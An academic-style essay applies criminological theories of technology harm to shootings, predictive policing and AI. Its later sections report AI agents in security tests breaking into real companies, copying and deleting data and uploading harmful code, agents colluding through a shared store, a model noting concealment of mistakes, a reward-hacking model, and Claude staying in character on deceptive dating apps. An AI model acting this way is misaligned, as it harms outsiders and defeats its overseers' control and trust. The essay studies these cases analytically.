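Sometimes the system that fails is one that nobody designed. On 6 May 2010 a major American share index fell 9 per cent within 20 minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The causes of this "flash crash" are still disputed. In the official account that Malik and colleagues summarize, it started with one firm's trading program, which kept to a 9 per cent share of trading every minute whatever the price. Other firms' programs reacted within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to step in. Each program may have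 done what its owner wanted, but the market as a whole had no designer, so it makes little sense to ask whether it was working as designed. The remedy also applied to the whole market, in the form of circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far.

### The arrangement in Wood's book

Wood's 2025 book arranges this material differently. One chapter is called "Design Modes", which suggests that it replaces the earlier question about working as designed. The title of the next, "Translation, Infusion, Zemiosis", combines two of the kinds from 2022 with a new term. "Doing Harm with Things" and "Harms Beyond Use" follow as separate chapters.

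Those last two titles resemble the original pair but, unlike it, divide cases by whether anyone is using the technology. The typist was using her keyboard and the runner was using her watch, yet both suffered generative harm. Their harms were not beyond use, but neither woman was doing harm with a thing in the ordinary sense. Cases like the runner's may be why zemiosis comes under a separate heading. Wood and Arpke-Wales still use the older contrast in their 2025 chapter. The book therefore seems to keep the idea behind the pair without using it as the main division.

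In an earlier list of contents, Wood's last chapter was called "From First-Order to Second-Order Harm Relations". The published title is "Higher-order Harm Relations", which allows for more than two orders.

### Results of results

The terms come from Wood's work with Ian Warren on predictive policing, in which police use statistical predictions to decide where to patrol or whom to watch. Wood and Warren call the direct harms of dealing with a technology first-order harms, and those that emerge from "the results of the results" second-order harms. They argue that prediction software might increase the harm ordinary law enforcement already does, partly because the ideal of neutral, automatic enforcement makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for a decision.

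Suppose two districts have equal amounts of drug dealing, and each patrol in either district records five offences a month. For historical reasons, six patrols work in the north and four in the south, so the police record 30 offences in the north and 20 in the south. If a program divides patrols in proportion to recorded crime, it will send six north and four south again, and the police will never learn from the records that the districts are alike. If the program instead moves one more patrol each month to the district with more records, the police will record 35 offences in the north and 15 in the south the next month, then 40 and 10. The software will seem to have predicted rising crime in the north, when the recorded increase came only from moving patrols there.

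In the example, the gap grows only if the program keeps shifting patrols toward the district with more records. In *Monitoring the Monitors*, a study of predictive policing in Italy, Gatti (2022) describes such a loop and says that the "evidence" against the marked areas grows exponentially, which is too strong as a general claim. The loop is also weaker for crimes that victims report themselves. KeyCrime, which the Milan police began using in 2008, predicts robberies of shops and other businesses, and a shopkeeper will usually call the police after a robbery whether or not a patrol was nearby.

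Gatti also describes a longer loop, which begins when an arrest leaves a young man with a police record that makes it harder for him to find work. Some prediction systems use social and economic data as well as crime records. One Dutch program used the number of people in an area who received benefits and, until at least 2017, ethnicity. If the young man and his neighbours are out of work, such a system may rate their area as a higher risk, which may lead to more police being sent there. His arrest would be a first-order harm of the software if its prediction sent the officers to his street. His unemployment and the later arrests of neighbours who had nothing to do with the original offence would be higher-order harms.

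Gatti nevertheless denies that this is generative harm in Wood's sense, because the software has not failed and there is no mismatch between its design and its use. He reads Wood too narrowly, since gambling machines do generative harm without any such mismatch. But he has good reason to put much of predictive policing outside that category, because its purpose is to catch people so that courts can punish them, and punishment deliberately sets back a person's interests, even when it is deserved. KeyCrime's promoters say that linking a series of robberies to one offender helps prosecutors bring the whole series to court, and they present longer sentences as part of the solution to crime. To that extent, the police are using the software as a means to harm, whether lawfully or not.

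Gatti's broader objection is to starting with the technology. Spending on police personnel in Italy fell by 6.4 per cent in real terms between 2008 and 2016, and prediction appealed to police forces short of money. Serving officers developed KeyCrime and a second program, XLaw, with police data, and then founded companies to sell them. XLaw's creator compares a typical thief to a worker who needs about 1,500 euros a month, so the program looks for crimes by people who need cash. Tax evasion costs Italy an estimated 103 billion euros a year, but neither program predicts it. Gatti concludes that the software speeds up a system that already punished the poor far more than the rich. Malik and colleagues similarly trace the Michigan case to austerity and outsourcing as well as to software.

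These causes need their own explanation, because a computer program doesn't explain why a state wanted to do without 400 employees. But the technology needs one too. Michigan could have pursued the same savings by ordering its clerks to be strict. Different clerks would have made different mistakes, whereas a bad setting in MiDAS applied to every claimant at once. Malik and colleagues report that the harm lessened when Michigan stopped using the system, and nothing suggests that the state had lost interest in saving money. If Gatti is right, switching off KeyCrime in Milan would change less. The police would still look for robbers and the prosecutors would still want long sentences, but building their cases would take longer.

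## Can one event be both kinds of harm?

A shooting can be both kinds of harm. It seems instrumental because someone wants to hurt a person and uses a gun to do it. But Wood also offers his kinds of generative harm partly to explain gun violence, and harm translation is the kind that fits most shootings. In harm translation, a technology invites someone who already has a harmful aim to carry it out in a form the technology makes possible. The idea comes from Latour's argument that a person holding a gun is a different agent from either the person or the gun alone.

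### Latour's gun

Latour (1994), in *On Technical Mediation*, wanted to "give activity back to objects" without concluding that objects control people. He explains the gun example in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his 1999 book *Pandora's Hope*, starting from the American argument over gun sales. He thinks both sides, which he admits he is caricaturing, wrongly assume that the person and the gun each have a fixed nature before they meet. The slogan "guns kill people", which Latour calls materialist, means in its careful form that carrying a gun changes the owner, so that a citizen who would otherwise only have been angry may become a criminal. The National Rifle Association replies that people do the killing, which implies that a person is good or bad from the start and the gun only speeds things up.

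Latour's alternative follows a single act through its stages. A man is angry and wants revenge, but something stops him, perhaps that he isn't strong enough, so he makes a detour and picks up a gun. He may then do exactly what he had planned, in which case the gun was just a tool. Or he may do what the gun is made for, whatever he had planned, in which case the materialists are right. Latour thinks a third outcome is more common, in which the man forms a new aim that was neither his original plan nor the gun's function. He had only wanted to injure someone, but with a gun in his hand, he wants to kill. Latour calls this change "translation", meaning a drift or displacement.

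He writes, "You are a different person with the gun in your hand", and says the gun is different too, since a gun pointed at someone who is screaming is no longer the gun in the drawer. He adds that the size of the change depends on everything else the person is connected to. This qualification is sensible, because a police officer who has carried a pistol for twenty years may hardly change when she picks it up. But it also makes the claim hard to test, since almost any amount of change would be consistent with it.

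Latour is willing to say that guns have goals, although he notes that engineers would prefer the word "functions". His argument also works with "functions", because it does not depend on guns having aims of their own.

### From translation to harm translation

Wood adds a condition that Latour did not set. In Elias's account of the 2022 article, harm translation requires that the person already had a harmful aim, and that pursuing it without the technology would still have hurt somebody. The intention to harm stays the same while the form of the harm changes. For example, a man who wants his former partner to live in fear might once have waited outside her house, but now he hides a tracker in her car. If the technology had given him the wish to frighten her, that would be zemiosis.

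Latour's own example is hard to classify. The man intended to hurt someone before he picked up the gun, but he did not yet intend to kill. If we describe his goal as "hurting his enemy", the case is harm translation, and if we describe it as "killing his enemy", it is zemiosis. Both descriptions are accurate, but the choice matters because the second draws attention to the worst thing the gun may have done, which was to turn a beating into a death.

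Wood's classification of harm translation as generative is also puzzling, because the concept describes someone using a technology to hurt somebody else. Elias says that it draws on extension theory and affordance theory, which she also associates with instrumental harm. Harm translation seems to count as generative because of the claim that technologies "invite" harm as well as making it possible.

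*Sharenting and social media properties*, which the criminologist Pamela Ugwudike co-wrote, illustrates this difference with Facebook. The share button lets people pass on a photograph, while recommended posts encourage them to engage. This encouragement works only if it suits the user's interests and abilities.

The paper applies harm translation to "sharenting", in which parents post photographs and stories of their children, often without the children's consent. The posts can expose the children to fraud and loss of privacy. According to the paper, most parents probably post in good faith, so they lack the harmful aim that Wood's definition requires. A fraudster who collects a child's name and birthday from the posts does have such an aim, and he uses the platform to achieve it. The harm to the child therefore depends on both the platform's effect on the parents and the fraudster's use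 of the platform.

### Inviting violence

Invitation is also part of one definition of technology-facilitated violence, criminologists' term for abuse and assault involving phones, social media, weapons and other devices. Mitchell, Wood and colleagues (2022), in *Technology-facilitated violence*, found that scholars had not agreed on what the term meant or what relationship it implied between technology and violence. They proposed a definition, which Elias quotes, in which an artefact makes a harmful aim possible or easier to achieve, and in doing so invites someone with that aim to use the artefact to pursue it.

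This definition covers the man who sends threats by phone. It excludes a man who beats his partner while a phone lies on the table, and a garage door that falls on someone. But it treats making an aim easier as a way of inviting people to pursue it, and a technology can do the first without the second. Suppose a man decides to commit a murder and then spends three weeks looking for a pistol. The pistol makes the murder easier, but he had decided on it before he saw the pistol. If the definition covers this case, "invite" means little more than "help", and the definition is close to the extension theory it was supposed to improve on.

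Wood and colleagues went on to argue that technology-facilitated violence is best understood as a form of harm translation. They distinguish four modes of translation and use them to analyse how a user's intentions and a technology's design combine to produce violence. A simple grid, not taken from their article, shows how intentions and design can vary. The user may choose the technology in advance or in the moment, and its designers may or may not have made it to injure people.

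Harms can differ in whether the person planned them and whether the object was designed to injure. A man who buys a pistol to shoot a business rival plans to use an object made to injure. A man who remembers during a quarrel that there is a pistol in the drawer reaches for the same kind of object without having planned to. The man with the tracker plans ahead, but if he bought a tag meant for finding lost keys, its designers didn't intend that use. In the fight with the screwdriver, the attacker had no plan and the tool wasn't designed to injure.

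Latour calls the actions a design prescribes its "script", and FutureLearn notes that users do not automatically follow it. The idea of invitation is most useful for the two unplanned cases, because it helps explain why the man acted when and how he did. To explain the planned cases, we mostly need to know what he wanted and what he could obtain.

### Does a gun change the person near it?

Experiments can help answer whether guns change people. Since 1967, psychologists have studied the "weapons effect", in which the presence of a weapon is supposed to make people more aggressive. In the original study, Leonard Berkowitz and Anthony LePage let participants give electric shocks to another person. According to Macmillan's *The Weapons Effect*, participants gave the most shocks when they were already angry and there were guns in the room.

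The usual explanation is priming, meaning that seeing a weapon brings aggressive thoughts to mind more easily. *Does the Gun Pull the Trigger* (1998), by Anderson, Benjamin and Bartholow, tested this by showing people a weapon or something harmless and then asking them to read a word aloud. Participants read aggressive words faster after seeing a weapon. PsyPost's *Study finds guns automatically prime aggressive thoughts* (2019) describes two later experiments, in which photographs of people with guns prompted aggressive thoughts even when the person was a "good guy". Photographs of Olympic shooters prompted fewer, so people may be responding to what they think a gun is for. Neither experiment measured aggressive behaviour.

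A 2018 meta-analysis by Benjamin, Kepes and Bushman combined 151 estimates from 78 studies with 7,668 participants. On a simple average, weapons increased aggressive thoughts, hostile interpretations of other people's behaviour, and aggression itself, but did not significantly increase anger. Some of these averages did not hold up when the researchers allowed for publication bias, and they concluded that the published literature tends to overestimate some of the effects.

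The journal had already issued an *Expression of Concern* (2017) about the paper after the researchers found errors in it. Retraction Watch reported in *After losing two video game-violence papers, co-author’s weapons paper is flagged* that the errors affected at least one of the main conclusions. Benjamin told the site that he and his colleagues "would urge considerably more caution" about the effect of weapons on behaviour.

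The older research was also in doubt. Former students and colleagues of Berkowitz tended to find the effect, while other teams, such as Arnold Buss's in 1972, often failed to reproduce it. *The weapons priming effect* (2016), a researcher's attempt to redo an earlier meta-analysis by Carlson and colleagues, warns that entering several results from one study can count the same control group two or three times, which makes the average look more precise than it is. The researcher could not tell whether Carlson's team had done this.

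A later book chapter, also called *The Weapons Effect*, still maintains that seeing a weapon can increase aggression in men and women of all ages, whether or not anyone has provoked them, and even when the weapon is a toy. But most of the studies took place in laboratories, and EBSCO points out that it is unclear whether the results apply elsewhere. Latour's example depends on weapons making people behave more aggressively, and the evidence for that is much weaker than the fairly good evidence that weapons bring aggressive thoughts to mind.

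Holding a gun might also change what people see. In an early experiment, Witt and Brockmole found that people holding a gun were more likely to report that someone else had one. A larger randomized trial, *Wielding a gun increases judgments of others as holding guns* (2020), did not replicate this bias, but found that holding a gun affected how quickly and accurately people judged. If this happens outside the laboratory, a gun could contribute to a shooting without making its owner more aggressive, because he might mistake a stranger's phone for a weapon and fire in what he thinks is self-defence.

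The 1967 experiment also shows how one event can involve both kinds of harm. The participants hurt people with the shock apparatus and never fired the guns. If the effect is real, the guns contributed to the harm by changing the participants, while the apparatus was the means of inflicting it. In a shooting, the gun may do both, which makes the two contributions harder to tell apart.

Even if the weapons effect does not exist, guns could still change what people decide to do. A man who avoids fistfights because he expects to lose may start a fight once he has a pistol and expects to win. His thoughts need not have become more aggressive. This is closer to the detour in Latour's story than anything the priming experiments tested.

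### Three readings of the distinction

Whether the killing in Latour's example counts as instrumental or generative depends on what the distinction is supposed to sort. It could put every harmful event in exactly one class, which would keep statistics from counting a death twice. But classing the killing as instrumental leaves out why a beating became a killing, and classing it as generative groups it with the villagers' poisoned well, although this man aimed at someone and pulled the trigger.

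One rule that could settle such cases is to count every event with a deliberate user as instrumental only. Harm translation would then no longer belong on Wood's list of generative harms. Malik and colleagues would also be wrong to say that the two kinds often overlap, since they never could.

The distinction could instead apply to causal contributions, and a single event can include several. Wood's 2021 wording favours this reading, since he wrote about "technology–harm relations" and proposed a "stratigraphy of harm" to uncover their different layers. In the same shooting, the gun can contribute both instrumentally, if the man could not have killed without it, and generatively, if he would not have wanted to kill without it.

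Some invented figures show how the two contributions combine. Suppose that in 100 violent quarrels with no gun within reach, the attacker tries to kill in 10 and succeeds in 2. In 100 similar quarrels with a gun within reach, the attacker tries to kill in 15 and succeeds in 9. The gun raised the success rate from 20 to 60 per cent, which is its contribution as a means, and the number of attempts from 10 to 15, which is its effect on people.

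If the gun had only raised the success rate, there would have been 6 deaths, or 4 more than without a gun. If it had only raised the number of attempts, there would have been 3 deaths, or 1 more. Together, these account for 5 of the 7 extra deaths. The other 2 came from extra attempts that succeeded only because the attacker had a gun, so they required both changes. There is no correct way to assign those 2 deaths to one kind of harm, but we can still work out how many people would have lived if one change or the other had not happened. If guns turned out to have no effect on how often people try to kill, there would be 6 deaths, and the gun's contribution would be entirely instrumental.

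This reading solves the puzzle about harm translation. Wood can list harm translation as generative because the gun changed the man's plans, and the shooting is also instrumental harm because he used the gun to carry them out.

A critic could object that this makes nearly all instrumental harm partly generative, since any tool influences its user's plans. For example, a hired killer might choose a rooftop because he has a rifle, when he would have chosen an alley if he had a knife. Wood and colleagues are open to this objection because they treat technology-facilitated violence in general as harm translation, which leaves little violence that is purely instrumental. A reasonable limit is to count a generative contribution only when the change in the person affects whether the harm happens, how bad it is or who suffers it. The rifle's influence on the killer would not count, because it changes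 where he stands but the same victim would have died either way.

The distinction could also sort the questions an investigator asks, which is how Wood and Arpke-Wales often put it. Read this way, it is a reminder to ask both what people did with a technology and what the technology did to them, and it cannot misclassify an event because it does not classify events.

But the questions have answers, and the answers differ from case to case. The rifle may not have changed the hired killer in any way that mattered, while the pistol in the drawer may have turned another man's wish to hurt into a decision to kill. Because these answers describe causal contributions, the reading based on contributions is the most useful of the three, and asking both questions is a good way to apply it.

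### Two questions for any case

Two more specific questions help identify the contributions: did the person have the harmful aim before encountering the technology, and does the harm result from something that person did? The table applies these questions to four cases involving guns.

| Case | Was the aim there before? | Does the harm pass through the person's act? | What the gun or its ammunition contributed |
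|---|---|---|---|
| A hired killer buys a rifle for a job | Yes | Yes | The means |
| An angry man who wants to hurt someone finds a pistol and kills him | The aim to hurt was, but the aim to kill was not | Yes | A change of aim, and the means |
| A peaceable man carries a pistol for a year, begins to look for confrontations, and shoots someone | No | Yes | A new aim (zemiosis), and the means |
| Lead from a firing range gets into a family's well | No | No | A direct effect on their health |

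Harm caused by someone's act is not always instrumental. The typist, for example, never meant to hurt her wrists. When several people are involved, the questions apply to each of them separately. The parents who posted photographs of their child had no harmful aim, but the fraudster who used the photographs did.

Whether someone already had the aim depends on how precisely we describe it, as Latour's example shows. A man may have wanted to hurt someone without ever having thought of killing him, so it is better to ask about the particular act as well as the general wish. Old messages, earlier threats or the date he bought the gun can show what he wanted. His own account is less reliable, because a defendant has a reason to say that he had no thought of killing until he saw the pistol.

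Some people have never lived without the technology. If a man grew up in a house full of guns, neither he nor anyone else can tell us what he would have wanted without them. As with lead, comparing many people would show only an average effect.

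## What harm is done to others through AI systems?

People can use an AI system to hurt someone just as they can use a phone or a pistol, and criminologists have mostly studied AI as a tool of this kind. Hayward and Maas's primer *Artificial Intelligence and Crime* (2026; first published in 2021) divides the subject into crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI.

In crimes with AI, the system is the offender's tool. In March 2019, criminals used software to copy a chief executive's voice and persuaded the director of a British energy company's subsidiary over the phone to transfer $243,000. Crimes against AI exploit weaknesses in the system. For example, researchers have shown that tampering with road signs can make a self-driving car ignore speed limits. If someone did this to injure the passenger, the harm would still be instrumental because the car would be the means of causing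 it.

Crimes by AI are more varied. In 2015, a group of artists released a program that bought random items on the dark web, and the Swiss police stepped in after it bought illegal drugs. Hayward and Maas call the AI an intermediary in such cases, and they worry that offenders could hide behind it. They also include a 2016 experiment in which a trading program learned by trial and error that it could make money by placing deceptive orders. No one had to choose that strategy, whereas a trader who did the same would be manipulating the market on purpose.

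A footnote in the primer also mentions that AI might provoke people to commit crimes, for instance if sex robots made their users less sensitive to sexual harm. That would be close to zemiosis. The scheme is mainly about offenders and their tools, and otherwise leaves out generative harm to users.

### The Grok images

In early 2026, Grok, the chatbot on the social media platform X, produced sexualized images of real women on request. *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) reports that users had it "undress" women in photographs or place them in pornographic scenes without their consent. Hundreds of the images appeared on X in the first few days. Officials in France and India announced investigations into X and called the images manifestly illegal.

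Mahr argues that the main harm of such images is not that they deceive anyone. In 2018, someone circulated a fabricated pornographic video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub in retaliation for her outspoken work. Few people believed it was real, but it still set off a flood of sexual abuse and rape threats. Women in this position report anxiety, depression and other symptoms of trauma. The harm also continues after the images appear. Arora, Miranda Mora and Zarzycka (2026), in *Deepfake Abuse and Gendered Digital Creative Violence*, drew on 12 interviews in Mexico with survivors and people who work on the problem. They describe survivors whom others blamed, whom institutions failed, and who had to take charge of their own safety online. (They also use the phrase "generative harm", apparently for harm done with generative AI, which is not Wood's meaning.)

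A man who asks for such a picture may want to humiliate the woman, or he may only want to look at it and give her no thought. The harm is instrumental either way, because the picture takes away some of her control over how other people see her, and it is exactly what he asked for. He resembles the manager who uses software to carry out redundancies while wishing the staff well.

Grok may also have contributed generatively, by helping to produce the wish for such an image as well as the image itself. Faking a picture like this once took some skill or special software. Someone who would never have gone to that trouble might type a single sentence after seeing others do it. It is impossible to tell from the images how often this happened, because a determined harasser and an idle imitator end up with the same picture.

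### Fraud and cybercrime

AI companies now publish reports on customers who misuse their systems. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, covers operations it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people on these apps, and at least 25,000 real people talked to them. The invented people accounted for about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 for each real person. Users paid for more messages once they had used up their quota.

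The studio also hired real people, about one for every three invented ones, to make video calls and do other things Claude could not. Its instructions to Claude looked like an ordinary request for role play, so no single conversation revealed that the studio was charging people under false pretences. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some in which the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude mentioned harm to the user in its written reasoning but stayed in character.

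The same report describes criminals who stole companies' data and threatened to publish it unless the companies paid. One group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, did nearly all the work. In the cyber operations Anthropic describes, people still chose the targets and looked through what the agents collected.

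Anthropic calls the additional harm someone can do with AI "uplift", and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Extension theory explains these cases well, because AI lets a swindler charm many more people but doesn't change his aim. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also includes cases of romance scams, and the company's summary, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), notes that offenders typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

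These reports cannot show how common misuse is. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, which it says are not typical, and a company sees only what happens on its own systems.

### Counting the incidents

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines a broader sample, the 499 incidents in two public databases in which generative AI was at fault. Two researchers practised on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest independently, and settled their disagreements by discussion. For each incident they recorded up to two harms, up to two kinds of victim, and every failure that had contributed. When a report didn't say whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed someone had. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong.

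Most of the harm fell on people who were not using the system. The most common cause was malicious use, found in 198 incidents, many involving deepfakes. When users were harmed, the most common cause was a false statement the system presented as fact. Li and colleagues conclude that people who choose to use generative AI get most of its benefits, while most of the harm falls on people who never chose to use it.

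The line between users and outsiders is less clear than this suggests. Li and colleagues count people as interacting with a system only if they do so directly and intentionally. The people on the dating apps wrote to Claude for days but thought they were writing to humans, so they would probably count as outsiders.

An earlier study by Velázquez and others, which Li and colleagues discuss, examined 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds and found the opposite. Most victims were using the system, and most harm was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which is plausible because a deepfake nearly always shows someone other than the person who made it. But the earlier study also used language models to classify its incidents, so some of the difference may come from the method.

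A bigger problem is that both studies depend on what people report. The databases define an incident as a single event, and in one definition it should also be sudden. This covers a fake video of a politician, but not someone's growing dependence on a chatbot or declining ability to think without one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such harm builds up slowly, is unlikely to appear in their data, and may fall largely on users. They also suspect that deepfakes are over-reported because they are sensational and easy to understand. The man who slept badly because of his phone would never have appeared in such a database, though the man who sent threats might have. So although the finding is good evidence that outsiders suffer a great deal of harm, it is poor evidence that users suffer little.

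### Agents that attacked real companies

In all the cases of malicious use, somebody wanted the harm or something that amounted to it. In 2026, several AI companies also disclosed cases in which an agent harmed outsiders without anyone wanting it to.

Companies test how well their models can break into computers by giving them exercises, each with an invented story, a target machine, and a secret to find on it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had left such exercises and entered the systems of real organizations. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the outside firm that built the exercises had left the connection open by mistake. The instructions also did not say which systems the models were allowed to attack. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

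The models behaved differently once they were online. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the invented target. In its reasoning, the model correctly identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise because it was reachable. It then copied user data and deleted records. An internal research model first concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, but stopped when it worked out that the systems were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems after trying and failing to abandon the task.

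Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in July, before it had found the fourth case. At the time, it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew this interpretation in September, after its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with stronger hints that the surroundings were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, given the same evidence without the task, were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue, and that the model was reckless in pursuing the task. The company found no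 attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise.

Other companies had similar incidents. In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a security test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traced this incident, too, to a configuration error. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Meta's statement, which attributes the error to Irregular, a testing firm. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. According to a report Willison excerpts, Irregular had run that test as well.

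### Malfunction, collision or actor?

Such harm does not clearly fit as either instrumental or generative. The testers asked the models to attack an invented target, so they did not use the models to harm anyone. Unlike the runner with the watch, the companies that were harmed did not acquire new habits or wants.

One could class the incidents as ordinary malfunctions, like a power cut that stops a breathing machine. The machine-written entry in the OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) does roughly this, describing the event as "use and malfunction". A good reason to do so is that Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), an American senator, calls "misconfigurations" unacceptable when so much is at stake, but this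 criticism of how careful the companies were is compatible with calling the incidents malfunctions.

The open connection explains how the models could reach real companies, but not why they attacked them. The internal research model stopped when it realized where it was, although in most of Anthropic's reruns it carried on. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful actions in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, so the connection was not the only fault.

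Alterity harm seems to fit better, because it covers cases where a separate thing hurts someone without changing them. The victims' unchanged wants are no reason to deny that the harm was generative, since a garage door that falls on a man doesn't change what he wants either. But the category also includes stubbing a toe on a table, so it does little to explain harm that an agent spent many hours planning.

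Most of these victims also did not deal with the technology almost as if it were another being, which Ihde calls an alterity relation. A company whose records were deleted may have had no idea what had deleted them. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) recounts a much better example of an alterity relation, from a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026. An agent invented several people to persuade a volunteer to accept harmful code into a software project. The volunteer argued with these people and turned them down, without knowing that they were a machine.

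The remaining possibility is that AI agents are a new kind of actor. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) argues that criminologists should stop treating AI only as a tool and recognize that AI agents have agency. Campedelli distinguishes deviant behaviour, which departs from what people expect of a system, from unlawful behaviour, which breaks a rule, and criminal behaviour, which breaks the criminal law. He bases part of his case on actor-network theory. This is weak support, because the theory also counts an automatic door closer as an actant, and the question is whether an AI agent differs from one.

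Lemieux and Abouzeid coded 18 incidents from 2026 and call the agents deviant but not criminal, because crime requires intent, which they do not attribute to the systems. They borrow an idea from the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued in 1938 that people under pressure to reach a goal will find their own means if the legitimate ones are blocked. In the three groups of incidents they examine most closely, an agent had a goal, could not reach it by permitted means, and used others. The largest case began in May, when an OpenAI agent left a note in an internal software store asking other agents for a missing file. Agents came to use the store as a message board, and later that month some found a way to reach the internet through it. In July, agents were working on a set of security problems, many of which no model had solved, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models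 and data. About 700 agents took part. Some declined to join, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical".

This pattern is weaker evidence that AI systems are actors than it looks. The theory of crime that Lemieux and Abouzeid find easiest to apply to machines explains offences by opportunity and poor guarding, and leaves out motive by design, so its success cannot show that the agents had motives. Their cases are also limited to those that somebody noticed and disclosed. Only the British test gives a total number of runs. Agents took unauthorized actions in 10 of its 122 runs, with internet access deliberately switched on.

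An actor forms aims and acts on them. The agents clearly formed intermediate aims. When one way of opening an account failed, Mythos 5 looked for another, though no one had told it to open an account. But a chess program also forms intermediate aims when it gives up a pawn to win a rook, so forming them is not enough to make something an actor in the way a person is. Unlike a chess program, Opus 4.7 changed course when it had reason to think that an action was unauthorized. Mythos 5, which did the most alarming things, was much less responsive to such reasons and in this respect less like a responsible person.

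Mythos 5's stated beliefs do not establish whether it represented its targets as simulated. Anthropic admitted that it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements about them, and its attempts to read the models' internal states gave only weak evidence. If Mythos 5 did represent its targets as simulated, it was not aiming to harm anyone real. Opus 4.7 comes closer to instrumental harm because it had identified the company as real and deleted the records anyway, though it assumed this was allowed.

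The security incidents resemble an attack by a trained guard dog. Suppose a trainer teaches a dog to attack a padded sleeve, someone leaves the gate open, and the dog bites a man whose coat looks like the sleeve. The open gate explains how the dog got out, but we also need to know how the dog tends to behave and who trained it. Nobody used the dog to hurt the man, so his injury is not instrumental harm by any human being. But unlike a falling garage door, the dog was pursuing something. The security incidents are also generative harm as far as the people involved are concerned, but to explain them we have to describe what the agent was trying to achieve and which means it chose, as we would for instrumental harm.

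### What was a trained system designed to do?

Wood's other distinction, between technologies that work as designed and those that don't, is harder to apply to a system like this. Engineers write out what a garage door should do, and developers of an AI model also write down how they want it to behave, but the model's behaviour comes from training, in which it attempts a huge number of tasks and a scoring system rewards some attempts over others. Pitt said that the drawings of a bridge show heights and no values. The numbers inside a trained model reveal even less, because nobody can tell from them how the model will act.

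Sometimes the training material makes the developers' intention plain. DeepNude, an app sold in 2019, turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Mahr reports that the developers had trained it only on images of women's bodies, because they expected male customers who wanted to see women undressed. The harm therefore came from the app working as designed.

A company can also reward behaviour it never wanted. While OpenAI was training its GPT-5.6 Sol model, copies of the model wrote notes instructing themselves to conceal mistakes, and often followed them. OpenAI suspects that deceptive answers had been earning higher scores. If so, the training rewarded the opposite of what the designers intended. In the MiDAS case, it was unclear whose design counted because vendors and officials may have wanted different things. Here, the conflict was within a single company, between its written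 aims and its scoring system.

Training can make a model more likely to attack. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face case, and none of its ordinary models carried out the attack. A version of Claude that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for good scores carried it out in 38 per cent of runs.

Anthropic looked for a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and did not find one. Mild forms appeared in 3.4 per cent of training episodes at the start and 2 per cent at the end, so training does not seem to have encouraged them overall. In a small number of episodes, the model justified reckless acts by saying that it was in a simulation. This was true, since the websites it was using were mock-ups, and some of those tasks had no proper solution because Anthropic had built them with flaws. Anthropic thinks that so much training in simulated environments may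 have made its models too ready to assume that they are in one.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only the first included exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure at an impossible task. The second version did slightly worse on tests of its conduct, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now believes that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. When it later retrained the model from a halfway point with more of these exercises, the median score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 2, compared with 4 for the released version.

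If "design" means what Anthropic wanted, Mythos 5 was not working as designed, because the company never wanted it to attack strangers. But Anthropic did want a model that kept going and asked fewer unnecessary questions, and it had picked the version with less practice in giving up. Asking whether a trained system worked as designed is less informative than asking what its developers rewarded, which version they chose, and what they knew about it at the time. Anthropic knew about the slightly worse scores, but it had never tested the model in a security exercise that looked partly real and had no permitted solution, so it did not know how the model would behave in one.

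## What do AI systems do to the people who use them?

Incident databases mostly miss harm that builds up slowly in a system's own users, so researchers use other methods to find it. The best is a randomized trial, in which they randomly assign people to different conditions so that any later difference between the groups should come from the conditions rather than the people. Most of the relevant trials involve chatbots and last between one conversation and a few weeks. Hospital records and companies' own statistics cover some harms that are too rare or too dangerous to test on volunteers.

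### Flattery

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it agrees with its users or praises them more than they deserve. This happens partly because companies train chatbots to satisfy users in the moment, and people tend to prefer answers that take their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided against the writer in every case, but the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases on average.

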